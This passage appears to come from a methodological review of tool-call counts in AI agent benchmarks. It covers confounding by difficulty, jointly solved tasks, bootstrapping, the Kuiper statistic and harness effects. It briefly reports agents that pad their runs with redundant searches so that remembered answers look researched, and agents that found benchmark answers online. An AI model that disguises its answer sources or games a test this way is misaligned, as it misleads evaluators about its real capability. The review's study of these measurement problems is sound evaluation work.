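A wrong crop increased DeepEyes's lead nearly as much as the right one. Measuring only its preference before and after each call would have made its crops look twice as useful as Qwen3-VL-8B's. DeepEyes usually makes one call and then answers, so it may not be ready to answer before that call.

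How much the crops helped Qwen3-VL-8B depended on its lead before the call. In 64 percent of its calls, the lead was already above 0.95, and the crops added almost nothing. In the remaining calls, the average gain was 0.55. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the average gain was −0.20, meaning that the real crops moved the model further from the right option than random crops would have.

Wang and colleagues then sort whole runs into four groups. A run is *calling without looking* if the lead was above 0.95 before the first call or no crop had a gain of at least 0.01. It is *looking without planning* if some crop helped, but the model either kept calling after its lead passed 0.95 or used up its calls. *Calibrated* runs have neither problem, and the fourth group is runs with no calls.

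| Model | No calls | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Points gained in calibrated runs | Total gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +7.6 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +3.3 | +5.5 |

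About a fifth of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs account for all of its improvement. This is the "illusion" in the title, since a higher average score can make it look as if tools help in most runs when they help in only a few.

The groups are defined using the correct answer, which makes the result less surprising. A run counts as calibrated only if some crop moved the model towards the correct option and the model didn't strongly favour that option beforehand, so we would expect most of the improvement to fall in that group.

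"Calling without looking" is also a harsh name for some of these runs. When a model is already confident and right, a crop that confirms the answer has a gain near zero, so the model may have looked carefully and found nothing to correct. But in about 58 percent of the runs in this group, the model had written its final answer before the call, compared with 28 percent of calibrated runs. These runs resemble the searches that begin with the answer already named, which makes careful checking less likely to explain the group as a whole.

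The measure can also miss a crop's later benefits, because it records the model's preference immediately after each crop. A crop that rules out the left half of the picture may score zero even if it leads the model to the right place next. The measure also requires the probabilities of individual words, so Wang and colleagues could apply it only to open models. Replacing every crop requires only control over the tools, so researchers could try that with closed models too.

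### Right answers with poor support

An answer can be right even though nothing in the run supports it. Wu and colleagues looked for such cases in the 800 runs in which their four models had access to reverse image search. A language model judged each final answer and marked any of six problems. One is a "modality shortcut", in which the model answers without making proper use of the image. Another is "over-retrieval laundering", in which the model makes several redundant searches but takes the answer from memory, so the answer only looks researched. Such a run would seem thorough if judged by its number of calls. The other labels cover sources that don't support the claim, right answers with wrong evidence, answers that contradict the image, and invented sources.

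Of the 800 runs, 568 reached an answer. Another 194 used up their ten calls before answering, including 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's runs, and the rest crashed or ended in a refusal. The table covers only the runs with an answer.

| Model | Runs with an answer | Right | Right with no problem marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 136 | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 31.6% | 28.6% |
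| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 124 | 61.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 22.9% | 22.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy consistently overestimates how often these agents are truly correct. But the second percentage cannot be higher than the first, because it adds a condition. The size of the gap is more informative, and it is small. The percentages correspond to 207 right answers, and the judge marked a problem in 16 of them. Nine of those 16 came from Gemini 3.1, which also had the most right answers.

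The measured rates of modality shortcuts and over-retrieval laundering depend heavily on the judge, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. When a judge from a different model family assessed 100 of the runs, it agreed with the original judge on the correctness of 98 answers. On modality shortcuts, the two agreed in only 25 runs. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.03 for this label, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For over-retrieval laundering, they agreed in 66 runs and κ was 0.30. Even a second judge from the original judge's own family reached a κ of only 0.26 on modality shortcuts.

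A further experiment suggests that modality shortcuts are hard to judge because a model can use an image without calling a tool. Wu and colleagues' definition includes runs with no image-related tool call. Gemini 3.1 had the highest rate of this label, but when Wu and colleagues read its runs, they found that it often identified the picture directly and skipped the image search. Judges could disagree about whether such a run ignored the image.

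As a test of whether the image mattered, 208 runs that had ended in a right answer were repeated with a blank image. Only two of the answers were still right, and in both cases the question's text contained enough information to answer it.

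## What may be inferred about capability or strategy

Claude Opus 5.5 averages about 21.5 tool calls per task on TAE-Bench, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averages about 17.3. From a gap like this, it is tempting to conclude that the model with fewer calls is more capable, or that the two models follow different strategies. Either conclusion depends on several premises:

1. A call or turn means the same thing for both models.
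2. The tasks behind the two averages are equally hard.
3. Each model chose when to stop.
4. The harness and its settings didn't cause the gap.
5. The calls did useful work.
6. The gap would appear again if both models repeated the tasks.

Opus is the more capable model here, solving 156 of the 191 tasks to Sonnet's 117. Both models ran in the same harness under the same counting rules, so the counts are comparable and the problem has another cause.

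### Models that stop too early or can't stop

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) advised comparing the number of turns only between models with similar scores, because a model can be "confidently wrong" and finish early without doing what the user wanted. In their study, a turn is any message between the user, the model and the tools. Their text-only benchmark, *TOOLSANDBOX*, has 1,032 tasks in which a model uses phone functions, such as contacts and reminders, on behalf of a simulated user.

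| Model | Score | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 12.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 12.4 |

Claude 3 Opus took fewer turns than GPT-4o but scored lower. Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged 11.8 turns, almost the same as Claude 3 Opus, although Lu and colleagues found a large performance gap between open and proprietary models.

At the other extreme, Command R and Command R+ averaged 29.7 and 30.0 turns, apparently because they kept reaching the turn limit. The released versions had no template for passing a tool's result back to the model, so they couldn't complete any task that needed several calls. Their turn counts therefore don't show when either model would have stopped without these constraints. Training limits can also affect when a model stops, as they did for Mini-o3.

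Comparing models with similar scores helps, but which model takes fewer turns still depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet scored within half a point of each other. When a task required changing a setting first, such as turning on mobile service, GPT-4 averaged 19.5 turns and Claude 3 Sonnet 16.1. When a task needed only one tool call, GPT-4 took fewer turns, with 4.5 to Claude 3 Sonnet's 5.3.

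### Difficulty as a hidden cause

Harder tasks tend to need more tool calls and also fail more often, so extra calls can look harmful if we ignore difficulty. Statisticians call it *confounding* when a third factor influences both of the things being compared.

The clearest cases involve a single model, since its ability stays the same. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how many calls AgentFounder made on several sets of text-only research questions. On GAIA, most runs had a similar, modest number of calls, and the model answered 72.8 percent of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, many runs were far longer, and accuracy was 39.9 and 31.5 percent respectively. If we pooled these runs and grouped them by number of calls, the groups with more calls would contain more of the hard questions,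 so accuracy would fall as calls rose even if every extra call had helped.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents. Seeing the layout, tables or figures helps with more than half of the questions. People also did worse when they took longer, answering 86 percent of questions correctly when they took less than a minute and 68 percent when they took more than ten. This doesn't show that they would have done better on the slow questions by answering faster.

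Comparing two models is also complicated because a question can be hard for one and easy for the other. On MADQA, Gemini 3 Pro and people using the same search tool both scored 82.2 percent, but people solved 54 questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini solved 53 that people missed. Cohen's κ for their agreement was 0.24, compared with about 0.43 between models of similar accuracy. Models or people with equal scores may therefore have succeeded on quite different questions.

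### Opus and Sonnet on the same tasks

Comparing models only on tasks they all solved removes much of this problem. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 all solved the same 91 TAE-Bench tasks. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| Tasks | Opus, calls per task | Sonnet, calls per task | Solved by Opus | Solved by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 191 | 21.5 | 17.3 | 156 | 117 |
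| The 91 that all three solved | 14.46 | 13.81 | 91 | 91 |
| The other 100 | 27.9 | 20.4 | 65 | 26 |

Opus averages about 4.2 more calls per task than Sonnet overall, but only 0.65 more on the 91 shared tasks. More than 90 percent of its extra calls come from the other 100 tasks, of which Opus solved 65 and Sonnet 26. So Opus doesn't generally need more calls than Sonnet to do the same work, though Haiku does, averaging 20.76 calls on the 91 shared tasks.

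It is less clear why Sonnet made fewer calls on the other 100. It may have stopped before it found what it needed, or further calls may not have helped. The existing averages can't distinguish these explanations, but asking Sonnet to continue after its first submission would help.

### What jointly solved tasks leave out

Comparing only jointly solved tasks also excludes the cases where Opus's extra calls may have mattered most. The 91 shared tasks include 83 routine tasks, more than half of those in TAE-Bench, but only eight strategic tasks, less than a fifth of those in the benchmark.

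Adding models to a comparison limited to tasks they all solved leaves fewer tasks, and hard ones drop out quickly. Only 18 of the 191 tasks were solved by all 27 models, and seven were solved by none. Of the 43 strategic tasks, 25 were each solved by at most eight models, compared with 15 of the 148 routine ones. Comparing all 27 models on their shared tasks would therefore show how strong models behave on work that the weakest model can also do.

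For this reason, Liu and colleagues mostly compare two models at a time. This keeps more tasks, but each pair has a different set. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra share 158 solved tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 share 95, so we can't directly compare the gap in one pair with the gap in the other.

Comparing only successful runs can also make the weaker model look more efficient than it is. Suppose it solves a hard task only when its first search happens to find the right page, and otherwise searches for a long time and fails. The comparison would include its short, lucky runs and leave out the long ones.

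Kimi-K3.1-Pro's runs were shorter than Kimi-K3's even on tasks that both models failed. On the 25 TAE-Bench tasks that both failed, K3.1-Pro averaged 73.7 calls and K3 averaged 114.1. On the 16 of these where both submitted a wrong answer, K3.1-Pro took 52 turns and K3 took 100.

### Adjusting for the task

A regression can include tasks that only one of two models solved. Liu and colleagues fit a formula of this kind to the successful runs:

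log(1 + calls) = task effect + model effect + error

The task effect is high for tasks on which models generally make many calls. The model effect is high for models that make more calls than others on the same tasks. Adding 1 allows for runs with no calls, since zero has no logarithm.

Suppose model A solves an easy task with 9 calls and a hard one with 39, while model B solves only the easy task, with 19 calls. A averages 24 calls over its successes and B averages 19, so A looks less efficient. The regression instead compares them on the easy task, where 1 + calls is 10 for A and 20 for B. It puts B at twice A's level and does not penalise A for solving the hard task.

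The formula assumes that this ratio is the same on every task. In the example, it predicts that B would need 79 calls on the hard task, because 1 + 79 is twice 1 + 39. That may be badly wrong, because two models could need the same number of calls on simple tasks and very different numbers on hard ones, and the regression would average over the difference. The regression also uses only successful runs, so it can't correct for lucky successes.

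The correlation of −0.72 between model size and calls across nine models comes from these model effects. When Liu and colleagues left out one company at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.72 to −0.57, so the result doesn't depend on a single company. Model size accounted for 63 percent of the variation in the model effects, but only 38 percent when each model was predicted from the other eight, so size is a fairly weak guide to how many calls a new model will make.

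### How certain the gap is

Even on shared tasks, a few unusual runs could cause a gap between models. *Paired bootstrapping* estimates how much the average difference might vary. Suppose model A's calls minus model B's are −6, −3, −2, 0 and +1 on five tasks, an average of −2. We draw five of these differences at random, allowing repeats. One draw might be −6, −6, −2, 0 and +1, which averages −2.6, and another might be −3, 0, 0, +1 and +1, which averages −0.2. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 percent of the averages form a 95 percent confidence interval.

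The method is called "paired" because it keeps both models' counts for each task together. A task that takes both models 60 calls contributes a difference of zero, so variation in task difficulty doesn't obscure the gap between the models. Liu and colleagues report intervals for six pairs from the same families.

| Model | Compared with | Shared tasks | Difference in calls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
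| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra | 158 | −3.8 | −4.8 to −2.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 102 | −4.6 | −6.8 to −2.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Kimi-K3 | 127 | −2.8 | −5.3 to −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95 | −7.2 | −9.0 to −5.5 |
| Qwen4-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 127 | −0.3 | −2.4 to 2.1 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 105 | −19.5 | −22.3 to −16.9 |

Five of the intervals lie below zero, though the Kimi interval is only barely below. When Liu and colleagues removed the 5 percent of tasks with the largest savings, about six tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's advantage fell from 2.8 calls to 0.6. MiMo-V2.6-Pro still had an advantage of 2.9 calls after the same check, so its savings are spread across more tasks. Liu and colleagues selected these pairs from a larger set, so the table doesn't show how often a newer or larger model makes fewer calls.

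The intervals include some random variation between runs, because each difference comes from one run per model. But they don't account for changes in the set of shared tasks. The models might solve a different set if they ran again, and TAE-Bench has no repeated runs to measure how much it would change.

Repeating runs is not always the best way to make an average more certain. Let T be the variance of the true gap from task to task, R the variance that comes from running the same task again, n the number of tasks and r the number of runs per task. Then:

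variance of the average gap = (T + R / r) / n

With T = 64, R = 36 and one run on each of 100 tasks, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is 1.0 call. Four runs per task reduce it to 0.85, while one run on each of 200 tasks reduces it to 0.71 with half as many runs in total. For estimating an average, it is therefore better to add tasks than to repeat runs, provided that suitable tasks exist. But repeated runs are needed to tell whether a model handles a particular task the same way each time.

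### Whether effort follows difficulty

A capable model might be expected to spend little effort on easy questions and more on hard ones. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* uses a measure called the Kuiper statistic to study how effort relates to success. The questions are sorted from the fewest steps to the most. Let yⱼ be 1 if the answer to question j is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ȳ be the overall accuracy. A running total adds up how far the answers so far lie above or below that accuracy:

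Dₖ = (y₁ − ȳ) + (y₂ − ȳ) + … + (yₖ − ȳ)

The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of D minus the lowest, including the starting value of zero. Suppose an agent gets six of ten questions right, including the five with the fewest steps. D rises by 0.4 for each of those five and reaches 2.0. If only the second of the next five is right, D falls back to zero, so the statistic is 2.0. The statistic is much smaller if right and wrong answers are well mixed.

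| Searcher on MADQA | Accuracy | Kuiper statistic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2% | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 25.8 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 52.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.9% | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 19.5% | 28.6 |

The MADQA researchers interpret a high value as poor calibration, meaning that an agent spends much of its effort on questions it gets wrong. This fairly describes wasted effort, but it doesn't show that the agent misjudged the difficulty, because the statistic measures whether effort is related to correctness, not difficulty. An agent that recognised the hardest questions and searched longest on them would probably still get more of them wrong, which would raise its score.

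The MADQA paper acknowledges that a low value is ambiguous too. The agent may know when to stop, or its effort may have little to do with the question. GPT-4.1 Nano has nearly the same value as Gemini 3 Pro, although it declined to answer 48 percent of the questions and got fewer than 20 percent right. If effort and correctness were unrelated, someone who got 82 percent of 500 questions right would still have a value of about 10 by chance. The value of 14.6 for people is not far above that.

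To test whether a model's effort follows difficulty, we need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model's own runs, such as the share of other models that solve each question or the time people need. We could then check whether the model makes more calls on harder questions. TAE-Bench shows such a pattern for its models as a group. The average run has at least 50 calls on 28 of the 43 strategic tasks and on 25 of the 148 routine tasks. These averages include failed runs, though, so some of the extra calls may come from models that were stuck.

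### Harness and settings

The same paper tests models on MADQA's questions in two harnesses. In one, the model sends search queries and looks at images of the pages found. In the other, called a recursive language model, it writes programs that go through the documents and can call further language models on parts of them.

| Model | Search harness: accuracy | Search harness: Kuiper | Recursive harness: accuracy | Recursive harness: Kuiper |
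|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 25.8 | 73.8% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 35.1 | 70.5% | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.8% | 64.8 | 64.2% | 30.0 |

GPT-5.2's effort is much more closely tied to failure than Claude Sonnet 4.5's in the search harness, but less closely in the recursive one. Someone who saw only one harness could attribute the difference to the models themselves. A step can also involve very different amounts of work in the two harnesses, so the researchers recommend using the statistic mainly within a single set-up. *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (Borchmann, 2026) reports that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $45 with the search harness and $850 with the recursive one, which was about ten points less accurate.

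In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The main results show how much a harness can affect accuracy, cost and tokens, but not how much it changes call counts.

On one web navigation benchmark, GPT-5 cost $171 to test in the SeeAct harness and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in the Browser-Use harness, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the harness differ, so we can't say which caused the ninefold gap in cost. Kapoor and colleagues also found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct. Using one harness for every model makes a comparison consistent, but that harness may still suit one company's models better.

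The researchers also compared harnesses built for particular benchmarks with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, and the general one was cheaper in 20 of 24. The same model could therefore look more accurate and more expensive with a specialised harness than with the general one.

Reasoning-effort settings also matter, but less predictably. In 21 of 36 comparisons, asking the same model to reason more gave equal or lower accuracy. If two models ran at different settings, we couldn't assume that the higher setting was an advantage, or that any difference in behaviour came from the models themselves.

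A model's name doesn't fully identify the system being tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed the model behind a name without notice, and that one service could route requests to differently compressed versions of the same model. Instructions can also affect when a model answers. One benchmark told agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes withheld an answer even though it had found the right information. In a log, such a run would look like a long search that failed to find the evidence.

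### From fewer calls to greater capability

A gap in tool calls that passes all these checks is a real difference in behaviour on the tasks compared, but it may still be weak evidence of a difference in capability.

The strongest evidence for a link comes from TAE-Bench, where the more accurate model made fewer calls in 19 of 22 related pairs. It also had a higher effective interaction rate in 19 of the pairs. But the pairs include only models whose overall accuracy differed by at least five percentage points.

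Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 just miss that threshold. Sonnet makes a third fewer calls than Haiku on their shared tasks, and the interval for this gap is far from zero. Yet Haiku solves 126 of the 191 tasks and Sonnet solves 117. Haiku solves more of the routine tasks (77.7 percent to Sonnet's 66.9), while Sonnet solves more of the strategic ones (41.9 percent to Haiku's 25.6). Treating fewer calls as a sign of greater capability would therefore rank the two models correctly on strategic tasks but not on routine ones.

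A model can also become more capable without making noticeably fewer calls. Qwen4-Max is more accurate than Qwen3.8-Max on both groups of tasks, but their call counts on shared tasks are almost equal. Conversely, a run can be short because the agent took a shortcut. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents came across the benchmark's answers online. A run that copies a published answer may need very few calls, so it would look excellent if judged by call counts alone.

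Anyone who can identify the tasks that every model solved already knows which tasks each model solved, and those results are better evidence of capability than the number of tool calls.

The evidence that better models share a strategy is even weaker, because the more accurate model batched a larger share of its calls in only six of the 22 pairs.

### What to report for each kind of claim

Reports on tool use usually make one of four kinds of claim, and each needs different data.

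| Claim | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Model A costs less | Tokens of each type, prices and time for all runs, including failures, and the cost per solved task |
| Model A has a habit | The same pattern in repeated runs, on several kinds of task and in more than one harness |
| Model A follows a different strategy | The order and content of calls on matched tasks, and how they change when the evidence changes |
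| Model A is more capable | Accuracy on all tasks, separated by difficulty, at several budgets and with the settings stated |

Which model appears more efficient can depend on whether a report counts calls or tokens, and whether it divides them by all tasks or only by solved tasks. On TAE-Bench, Opus 5.5 makes more calls per task than Sonnet 5.5, but dividing all its calls by the tasks it solves gives 26.3, compared with 28.2 for Sonnet. Opus uses more tokens per solved task, about 1.4 million compared with about 1.1 million for Sonnet.

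A habit should persist when the task or the harness changes. GPT-6 Astra makes tool calls one at a time on both routine and strategic tasks, but the *OpenVLHarness* logs can't show whether this is a habit, because that harness's instructions rule out batching. A fair test would run each task several times in a second harness that allows batching.

The content of a model's calls can reveal more about its strategy than the number of calls. The MADQA paper measured how much the meaning of a search query changed from one search to the next. On its scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5's queries changed by 0.38 per step and GPT-4.1 Nano's by 0.10. Counting calls would not distinguish a model that searched for five different ideas from one that searched five times with rewordings of the same query. Models whose queries changed more tended to be more accurate, but that doesn't show that making a weak model change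 its queries more would help it.

First attempts can also be informative if the log shows what information the model had. On MADQA, people answered about half of the questions correctly after one search, while Gemini 3 Pro answered about 12 percent correctly. Borchmann describes agents as five times less efficient than people overall. Part of the gap after one search may come from worse queries, but Gemini may also have found some answers in that search and kept checking them before answering. Forcing it to answer after each search would show how much of the gap comes from checking.

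A claim about capability should include the step budget it applies to. Gemini 3 Pro is the most accurate agent on MADQA with up to ten steps, but it does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three or fewer. A curve of accuracy against the number of steps would show both results.
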